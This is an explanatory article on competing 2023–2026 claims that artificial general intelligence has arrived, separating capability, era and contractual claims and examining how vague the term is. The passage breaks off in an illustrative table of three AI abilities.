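# Claims that artificial general intelligence has arrived, and why AI is described in terms of before and after

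## What people mean when they say that AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system with broad abilities at about the human level or above. Researchers and companies disagree about a more exact definition. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. In the first week of September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each announced that AGI was no longer hypothetical. They made similar-sounding but different claims, and different evidence would bear on each.

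### The basic terms

Human-level AI is a looser phrase for much the same thing, and its weak point is the human. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over all humanity, or many people working together. The phrase also runs together how good a system is and how wide its range is, which can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, writes the journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. (A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. ChatGPT runs on one.)

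Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term to AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that he uses a test in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer ends up hiring it. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money in them. The term describes only the effects of AI, so the change could come from one general system or a thousand specialised ones.

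Much of the evidence about what a system can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model with memory, tools and instructions, and changing the harness can change the score substantially. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the foundation maintains and that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in a harness where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long sessions.

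OpenAI had already reported the same effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels in OpenAI's own. Both kinds of score are accurate, and ARC Prize uses them for different purposes. It uses the official harness to compare models on equal terms, and the maker's harness to see what a model can do in the setup designed for it.

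### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote the paper to warn that automated arms production could destabilise relations between roughly equal powers. He used the term for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge and to do the work of a human mind in practically any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He thought machines would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass "human equivalence" altogether.

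The term spread separately through the title of a book. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful AI with broad capabilities. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends by email for ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, where he admits he did not love the phrase and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

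The editors decided against "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive as a label for a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The people who rallied around the new name were, in Musser's account, outsiders who had held on through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a slump in the field's fortunes, and who wanted the field to return to its large ambitions after years of narrower work. Goertzel told him that people who talked of building real thinking machines in those days were seen as nutcases. Goertzel never claimed that AGI had a sharp boundary. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others, and that nobody has a clear idea of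 what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. He calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Anyone who asks today whether AGI has arrived is asking a yes-or-no question about a term that its promoters chose for a direction of research.

### The older idea of a single decisive event

The expectation that everything will change at one moment is older than the term "AGI". The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention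 that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for an event of this kind. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, causing a "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth".

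Good and Vinge both made superhuman machines the trigger. A system that only equals people in every area would count as AGI under many definitions but would not meet Good's threshold. His explosion also requires each generation of machines to be able to design a better one. Gubrud had joined the two lines of thought by 1997, when he cited Vinge and expected AI systems with human-equivalent general knowledge to help improve themselves. A reader who knows this tradition can easily take "AGI has arrived" to mean that the explosion has begun, which would need separate evidence.

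### Capability claims

A capability claim is the claim that a named system meets a stated definition of AGI. On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", crediting GPT-6 Astra. He named a system but did not define AGI, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted. His claim cannot be checked until somebody supplies a definition.

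Definitions of AGI are easy to find. When Franzen (2026) reported Astra's launch in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, he used the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under either definition, whether AGI has arrived is a question of evidence, and anyone with access to the system and a fair sample of tasks can help answer it. No one's answer is final, because no regulator certifies AGI and no independent test for it exists.

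It is easier to disprove such a claim with a test than to prove it. A system fails ARC Prize's definition if it cannot learn some skill that ordinary people pick up, but mastering one more set of games shows only that it can learn a small sample of what the definition covers. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position after Astra's near-perfect score. It pointed out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, while the real world is more open.

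Even a well-supported capability claim establishes only what a system can do. It leaves open whether anyone will use the system or can afford to, and it does not by itself change anyone's legal position.

### Period claims

A period claim is the claim that a new historical era has begun. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made one when he closed the press briefing on Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". For his claim to be true, life and work would have to be lastingly different from about that date, and the date would have to look like a sensible starting point for the era. No test run that week could have shown whether either condition was met.

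Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggests that future observers might look back at Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman therefore made a hedged claim about capability as well as a suggestion about how people might later date AGI's arrival, and one could prove right without the other.

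In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) compares Astra with the first smartphone, which opened the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. He concludes that Astra may mark the start of an AGI era but does not prove that AGI has arrived. This position is consistent, so a person can accept the claim that a new period has begun while rejecting the claim that AGI-level capability exists.

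In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI already existed, because the language models of the time could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. If they were right by their own definition, AGI had existed for about three years when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

If the claim that a new period has begun is ever settled, it will be by historians and ordinary usage, and it will be late. Until then, the claim serves as advice about how to plan. Bauschard, who writes about education, thinks schools should act on it without waiting for agreement on a definition of AGI, because a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before every philosopher accepts that it is AGI.

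### Triggering declarations

A triggering declaration is a formal statement that AGI exists which changes someone's rights, payments or duties. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract that provided for one. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. Verification would have ended the companies' revenue-sharing agreement. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030.

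Such a statement takes effect when the authorised people make the finding in the agreed way, whether or not anyone else agrees. A machine that met every published definition of AGI would not have ended any payments unless OpenAI declared AGI and the panel was convinced. A contract's criterion for AGI need not concern abilities. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which a company could in principle earn from a quite narrow product.

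This trigger no longer existed when Astra launched. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Asked at the September briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the report that Siegler quotes.

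Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 bears differently on each of the three. It partly supports a capability claim under ARC Prize's definition, but the 62.7% in the plain harness weakens that support, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The score has little bearing on whether an era began in 2026, which depends on what people go on to do with such systems. Under the 2025 contract, the panel would have weighed it as one piece of evidence. Outsiders could have learned something about the model from the panel's finding, since experts would have examined it, but only relative to whatever standard the panel applied.

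### Forecasts

A forecaster can predict that AGI will exist by some date, or give a probability that it will, without having a particular system in mind. Vinge's essay, which also circulates as *The coming technological singularity*, quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. The century ended without one. In 1993, Vinge himself predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A dated forecast can be checked only if the forecaster has also defined AGI. Otherwise, once the date passes, people can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

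Some public statements about AGI mix forecasts with claims about the present. According to Musser's summary, OpenAI's position on Astra is that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. People can examine Astra now to see whether AGI has arrived with it. If AGI is only imminent, the system that would qualify does not exist yet, so tests of Astra can make the prediction more or less plausible but cannot settle it. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era also contains a forecast, because whether an era began in September 2026 depends on the years that follow, while Huang's "AGI has arrived" is only a claim about the present.

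## Who has declared AGI since 2023, and how others replied

Researchers began declaring some form of AGI in March 2023, within days of OpenAI releasing its model GPT-4. An economist and four academics at the University of California San Diego also made declarations before the executives Brockman and Huang did. The academics' arguments are easier to examine than the executives' announcements, because the academics explained what they meant by general intelligence.

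### Two claims from 2023

In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. It did well enough that they described it as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. This was a cautious claim about capability, since "sparks" implies no particular standard for AGI.

The main objection dated from 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces it to François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. Chollet argued that a benchmark score measures skill, and that enough training data can give a system skill without giving it any general ability to reason. Testing a model on novel tasks partly answers this objection, but it is hard to tell how novel a task is to a model trained on much of the internet, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data.

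Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further that October in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, predicting that people decades from now would recognise the leading models of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI. They wrote that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of it. They admitted that the models invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong. Norvig, quoted in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, defended the claim by saying that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", as powered flight arrived at Kitty Hawk in 1903 long before anyone had solved aviation. The comparison shows that a first example can be a poor one. But anyone watching could see that the Wrights' machine flew, and the comparison doesn't help decide whether language models are an example of AGI at all.

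Agüera y Arcas gave a fuller argument on that question when Musser interviewed him in September 2026. A language model's only task is to predict the next word, but to do it well the model must learn a great deal about the world. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. Human brains do not seem to work this way, since people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language and reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

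The essay made a claim about what the models could do and added a forecast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, became a regular critic of such declarations. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) compared it to an expectation from the 1960s, which he attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that a summer's work would solve computer vision. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raised a more specific objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Bach judges a system by how it acquires its abilities and Agüera y Arcas by how broad they are, so they can agree about what the models do and still disagree about AGI.

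### Tyler Cowen on o3

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote the same day that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he dismissed benchmarks and gave no definition of AGI, suggesting that it might be like pornography: "I know it when I see it." To make his case, he invited readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

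Despite its title, the post does not claim that a new period has begun. Cowen wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. In a second post a day later, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he did not mind if readers preferred not to call o3 AGI, as long as they admitted that it beat humans on a vast array of topics. He conceded that quite simple questions could trick it. In an earlier post, which Siegler links to, about Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, Cowen had called the concept of AGI not especially well-defined and said that a system unable to dribble a basketball "with smarts" is not general.

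In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus objected that Cowen had ignored every published definition of AGI, including the classic one, which is roughly a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. He also collected errors that users found within hours. On one set of addition problems, o3 got about 87% right, while ordinary software would get them all right. These errors weaken Cowen's claim less than Marcus supposed, because Cowen granted that o3 made mistakes. Marcus's better point is that Cowen never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not, so nobody could say what evidence would have counted against him.

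Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI because of the problems of defining it (quoted in Willison 2025), though Marcus had counted him among those who admitted that o3 fell short. Mollick suggested the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where they fail.

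### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case that AGI has arrived came in February 2026, from a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a data scientist who also works in philosophy. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* in Daily Nous.

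1. Humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody does.
2. General intelligence is breadth combined with depth: strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.
3. It does not require perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual person has either. Nor does it require a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
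4. People credit one another with general intelligence on the strength of conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines on the same kind of evidence.
5. Current language models supply that evidence at two levels out of three. They can hold a conversation: in a test at UC San Diego, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. They also perform like experts, with gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. Few people reach the remaining level, revolutionary scientific discovery.

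They therefore conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. This is a capability claim with a definition. They end with a period claim, comparing the arrival of such machines to the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin and predicting that our place in the world "will not be the same". A reader could accept all five premises and still think the period claim is premature.

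### Objections to the *Nature* argument

Philosophers began objecting in the comments on Daily Nous, a news site for their profession. Kenny Easwaran questioned the first premise. Chen and colleagues treat Alan Turing as a forerunner. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but Easwaran doubts that he would have applied it to intelligence. In his 1950 paper, Turing asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title. If humans do not have general intelligence either, comparing the models with humans shows only that the models resemble us.

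Daniel Story found that Chen and colleagues do not use their definition of AGI consistently. They define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, and some of those tasks involve moving a body, which a language model lacks. Chen and colleagues call the objection about bodies an anthropocentric bias, and point out that people would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent. Story agrees that they might, but says such an alien would still fail a definition based on human tasks. Will Conner, who described himself as a novice on the subject, similarly objected that the alien is an example of intelligence, while the dispute is about general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, but this would make the definition fit language models much better than the original did.

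Conner also wanted a fuller discussion of agency. On one plausible view, a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not set their own goals, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it only answered questions. Conner thinks this reply restates their position without defending it.

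Tim Maudlin attacked the fourth premise. In principle, a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks it reasonable to demand more from a machine than from a person, just as a shopper who can usually tell real fruit at a glance can no longer do so once she learns that somebody has been filling the shops with convincing fakes. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him, Maudlin answered that output alone could not. His position is consistent, but it makes every benchmark irrelevant. It also leaves the question hard to settle by other means, since he grants that nobody understands how human brains produce intelligent behaviour.

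*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, offers evidence for a similar worry. It is an extended version of a reply they published in *Nature*. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models tended to give a firm answer anyway. Matching ratings can therefore hide a difference in judgement that would matter when the models are used.

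Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term had meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that current systems were too brittle and too dependent on human direction to qualify. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but Chen and colleagues had already argued that profit and efficiency are possible results of general intelligence, not part of its definition. They also discounted AI proofs of open mathematical problems as a rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes applied to problems that were merely obscure. That assessment is now out of date, because in November 2026 AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for 167 years.

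*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same, and suggests that the real problem may be the question itself. The move matters for the headline claim because many readers take "AGI" to include abilities that the five premises don't mention, such as replacing workers.

### Jensen Huang's first declaration

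Huang's post about Astra was his second declaration of the year. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AGI would come in five, ten or twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to Lockwood's notes on the episode. "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman then asked whether an AI system could run a company. Huang thought it possible because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever."

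Huang was therefore answering to a standard that Fridman had proposed, a company worth a billion dollars, and he read it generously enough that an AI system could qualify by producing one hugely popular app and then going bust. TechSpot described the result as a "momentary commercial threshold" with little connection to a lasting human-level mind. Huang's claim was about capability and came with a definition, but few researchers would define AGI that way. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted the claim with recent research papers that found AGI had not been achieved and proposed new ways to measure it.

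Later in the same conversation, Huang explained why the claim seemed less momentous to him than to his audience. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he calls intelligence a "commodity", a working loop of perception, understanding, reasoning and planning. He says he already manages 60 people who are "superhuman" to him in their own fields. The headline of TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* presents him as playing down the term altogether.

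### Greg Brockman's briefing on GPT-6 Astra

Brockman hedged nearly everything he told reporters on 3 September. He called AGI fuzzy and said only that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the report that Siegler quotes. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him on when people might say AGI arrived, looking back in a couple of years: "I think it's going to be about this time". He added that it "might be about this model".

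Brockman was more direct about whether Astra itself qualified. "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves," he said, and then added, "I think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes these words alongside one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Brockman said something similar in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, that "for me personally" AGI had been reached. He also called AGI a "spiritual concept" before closing with his welcome to the AGI era.

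Both his capability claim and his period claim were personal, and he based them mostly on what Astra could do. He stressed that it could control a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed, and he cited its high score on ARC-AGI-3. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Huang specified a definition or a test.

Siegler predicted the same day that every headline would be the closing line, and he was close. The headline on Fried's report attributes "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI, although the article makes clear that Brockman was stating a personal belief. The page's browser title, that OpenAI "says it may represent AGI", is milder. Constantin's headline, that Brockman "says AGI has arrived", fairly summarizes "I think we're there" but omits the invitation to disagree. A month later, Live Science's headline,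 *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, turned "not unreasonable to feel" into a claim by the whole company.

### Huang's post of 6 September

Huang did not hedge. Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, prints his post in full. It opens with the Nvidia hardware behind Astra's training, more than 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips, and notes that OpenAI had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years. "AGI has arrived" comes next, with congratulations to OpenAI. The post closes with "400K GPUs coming online next". (GPUs are the processors on which companies train and run AI models.)

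Huang's announcement appears between two counts of Nvidia's products. TechSpot pointed out his commercial interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. That interest doesn't make his claim false, but it is a reason to want an argument, and he gives none in the post. In March, he had at least been responding to someone else's definition of AGI.

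News coverage confused Huang's claim with Brockman's. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, quotes Huang's post accurately, but the page's browser title says he declared that the "AGI era has arrived". Huang wrote nothing about an era. The change turns a claim about capability into one about a historical period, and a reader who saw only the browser title could not tell. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the markets did not react.

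### How researchers replied in September

Marcus objected to AGI by "corporate fiat". He had earlier accused Cowen of declaring AGI by royal decree, but the charge has more force against executives whose companies sell the product. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he agreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh added that the term was less meaningless to a company that needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

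Walsh also predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and said he would eat his hat if they didn't. Such examples would count against the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but much less against Chen and colleagues, who do not require a system to master every task.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought the evidence could not support a verdict because no definition of AGI is stable enough to measure against. She asked which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with what tools. She thought OpenAI's other definition, which is based on "economically valuable work", contained a hidden value judgement, since wages and regulation help decide what counts as valuable, and care or ethical judgement may count for little. Johnson also said she did not believe Astra had achieved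 AGI, though her argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody can yet say whether it has.

Ben Goertzel, who had helped to name the field, told Musser that in his own use Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster and let him get more done. He also said it lacked a creative spark. This is one expert's impression, and only the remark about creativity counts against Astra as human-level AI. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can, and nothing more, would pass most definitions.

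Siegler objected instead to announcing an era, which he wrote makes it seem that the whole world will change overnight, when it would not. He thought it could matter far more that, according to the briefing, earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If that kind of work accelerated, AI would be helping to produce its own successors. Bauschard called Astra itself "proto-AGI" because he saw no public evidence of robust ability across the full range of real life.

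### After the mathematics results

The dispute over Astra continued into October, when independent researchers told Live Science that its record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts, the instructions given to a model. By then OpenAI had abandoned the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Neither Brockman nor Huang appears to have retracted his claim by early December.

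The next notable declaration came from Carl Franzen, a journalist who had also reported Astra's launch. His VentureBeat article of 27 November, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), reviewed ten days in which AI systems had helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. The systems had also contributed to new proposals in fundamental physics, and a 16-year-old high school student had settled several conjectures with AI software that she ran from her laptop. Franzen asked whether the singularity had come. He wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but that a "post-human Singularity" had not arrived, because human researchers still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.

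Franzen claims that a new era has begun, and the evidence is better than it was for Brockman's claim, since mathematicians can inspect the proofs and compare the pace with earlier decades. But it covers only mathematics and some of physics, a small part of what a new era would have to change. The same results bear on the capability claim that Chen and colleagues made in February. They had treated revolutionary discovery as a level beyond what general intelligence requires, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong candidate for that level. The results don't weaken Maudlin's objection, because he never disputed that a machine without intelligence could produce impressive output.

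## Is there a line to cross?

Franzen wrote in November 2026 that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but he did not say what quantity had reached a threshold. Some thresholds are natural, such as the temperature at which water boils, 100 °C at sea level. People choose others, such as the age of 18 at which many countries treat a person as an adult. Announcements that AGI has arrived tend to imply a natural threshold, a point at which AI itself changes. There is little evidence of such a point for AGI as most people define it, but the case is stronger for a narrower event, the automation of AI research.

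### Sudden in what respect?

People who expect everything to change at once may expect a jump in what AI systems can do, in how those systems affect the world, or in what people notice. Any of these can happen without the others.

AI's effects can jump while its ability rises steadily. A car that can drive itself along 95% of a route still needs a driver, so its owner saves nothing on wages until it can drive the last 5% too. Ability can also jump with no effect if nobody uses the new system. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and didn't try another until 2026 saw three years of progress at once, even if that progress was gradual.

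In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. They conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people forecasting different stages. In one survey they cite, AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Clearer terms would settle only part of the dispute, however, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree even when they share a definition.

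### The paradox of the heap

AGI is a vague term, a word with clear cases on both sides and no exact boundary between them. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a machine that surpassed every person at everything clearly would be. Philosophers have argued about such words since the fourth century BC, when Eubulides, of the Megarian school, is thought to have devised the sorites paradox (from *soros*, the Greek for "heap"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out in steps like these:

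1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
3. If two grains do not, then three do not, and so on up to a million.
4. Therefore a million grains of wheat do not make a heap.

Each step looks sound, yet the conclusion is false. The steps depend on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that a tiny difference can never change whether a vague word applies. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap.

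The same argument applies to AI models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was not AGI, and no single small improvement turns a system that is not AGI into one that is. It seems to follow that no series of small improvements could ever produce AGI. The reverse argument starts from a future system that is AGI and seems to show that GPT-2 was AGI too. People reason this way when they deny that a new model is AGI only because it is slightly better than the last one, or accept it as AGI only because it is slightly worse than some future system that would qualify.

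Most philosophers of vagueness think the argument has a flaw, but they disagree about where. Epistemicists think "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover, so one of the steps is false. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither if the results are mixed. "This system either is AGI or is not" is then true of a borderline system, although neither half is true by itself. Both theories imply that a series of models running from clear failures to clear cases of AGI contains a first AGI. Epistemicists think it is one particular model, though nobody can know which. Different ways of making "AGI" precise pick out different models, so supervaluationists conclude that it is not true of any particular model that it was the first.

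More testing may not settle whether a model counts as artificial general intelligence, even when its strengths and weaknesses are known, because the term has no agreed boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness includes a similar question, whether cutting one head off a two-headed man would decapitate him, which no further examination of the man would answer. Most doubtful cases are different, because a better way of checking would settle them. A test can show, for example, whether a model can learn an unfamiliar card game.

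Vague words are still useful. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares two graphs for applying the word "tall" to men. In one, the answer changes from no to yes at a fixed threshold of 180 cm. In the other, the threshold varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, which produces a smooth curve. On that curve, a man of 180 cm has an even chance of counting as tall, a man of 185 cm about an 84% chance, and a man of 190 cm about 98%. A single centimetre never decides whether a man is tall, but twenty centimetres nearly always do, so a listener who hears that a man is tall learns something about his height. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) makes a similar point about "heap". People manage well with a casual impression of what a heap is until, for example, a local council wants to fine somebody for dumping one.

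### Useful from far away

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as a destination for a drive. From far away the direction is clear, but as people get close they can disagree about whether they have arrived. A family in Denver can set off west for the Bay Area without knowing where it begins. Once they are close enough to argue over whether Vacaville counts, they need a more specific destination, such as a street address.

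Irving made the comparison in June 2026, in an interview with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Although the boundary is disputed, he still expects an important change, a "phase shift", as models move beyond human intelligence.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reached a similar view in a 2026 essay, where she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the best AI systems could each do only one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam, the term referred to something clearly different. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others', so one person who says "AGI" may mean o3 with tools while another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans. Toner thinks the term had stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general, unlike earlier systems, but still below human level in most respects.

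She advises people who expect a sudden change to name the event they think will cause it and explain why. Her candidates include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people, which could destroy jobs permanently. She also lists AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips, and AI that becomes conscious. Some of these are vague too ("as adaptable as people" has no exact boundary), but each comes with a reason to expect consequences, and people can examine that reason separately from the label.

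Toner attributes the trouble to the uneven abilities of current systems, which are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. AGI depends on many abilities, unlike "tall", which depends only on height. If those abilities had all reached human level together, the various definitions might have been met at about the same time.

### Three abilities and one bar

An invented example shows how much unevenness matters. Suppose an AI system has three abilities, which start at 70, 50 and 20 points. Each gains 10 points a year, up to a maximum of 100, and everyone agrees that 80 counts as human level.

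| Year | Strongest ability | Middle ability | Weakest ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 46.7 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93.3 |

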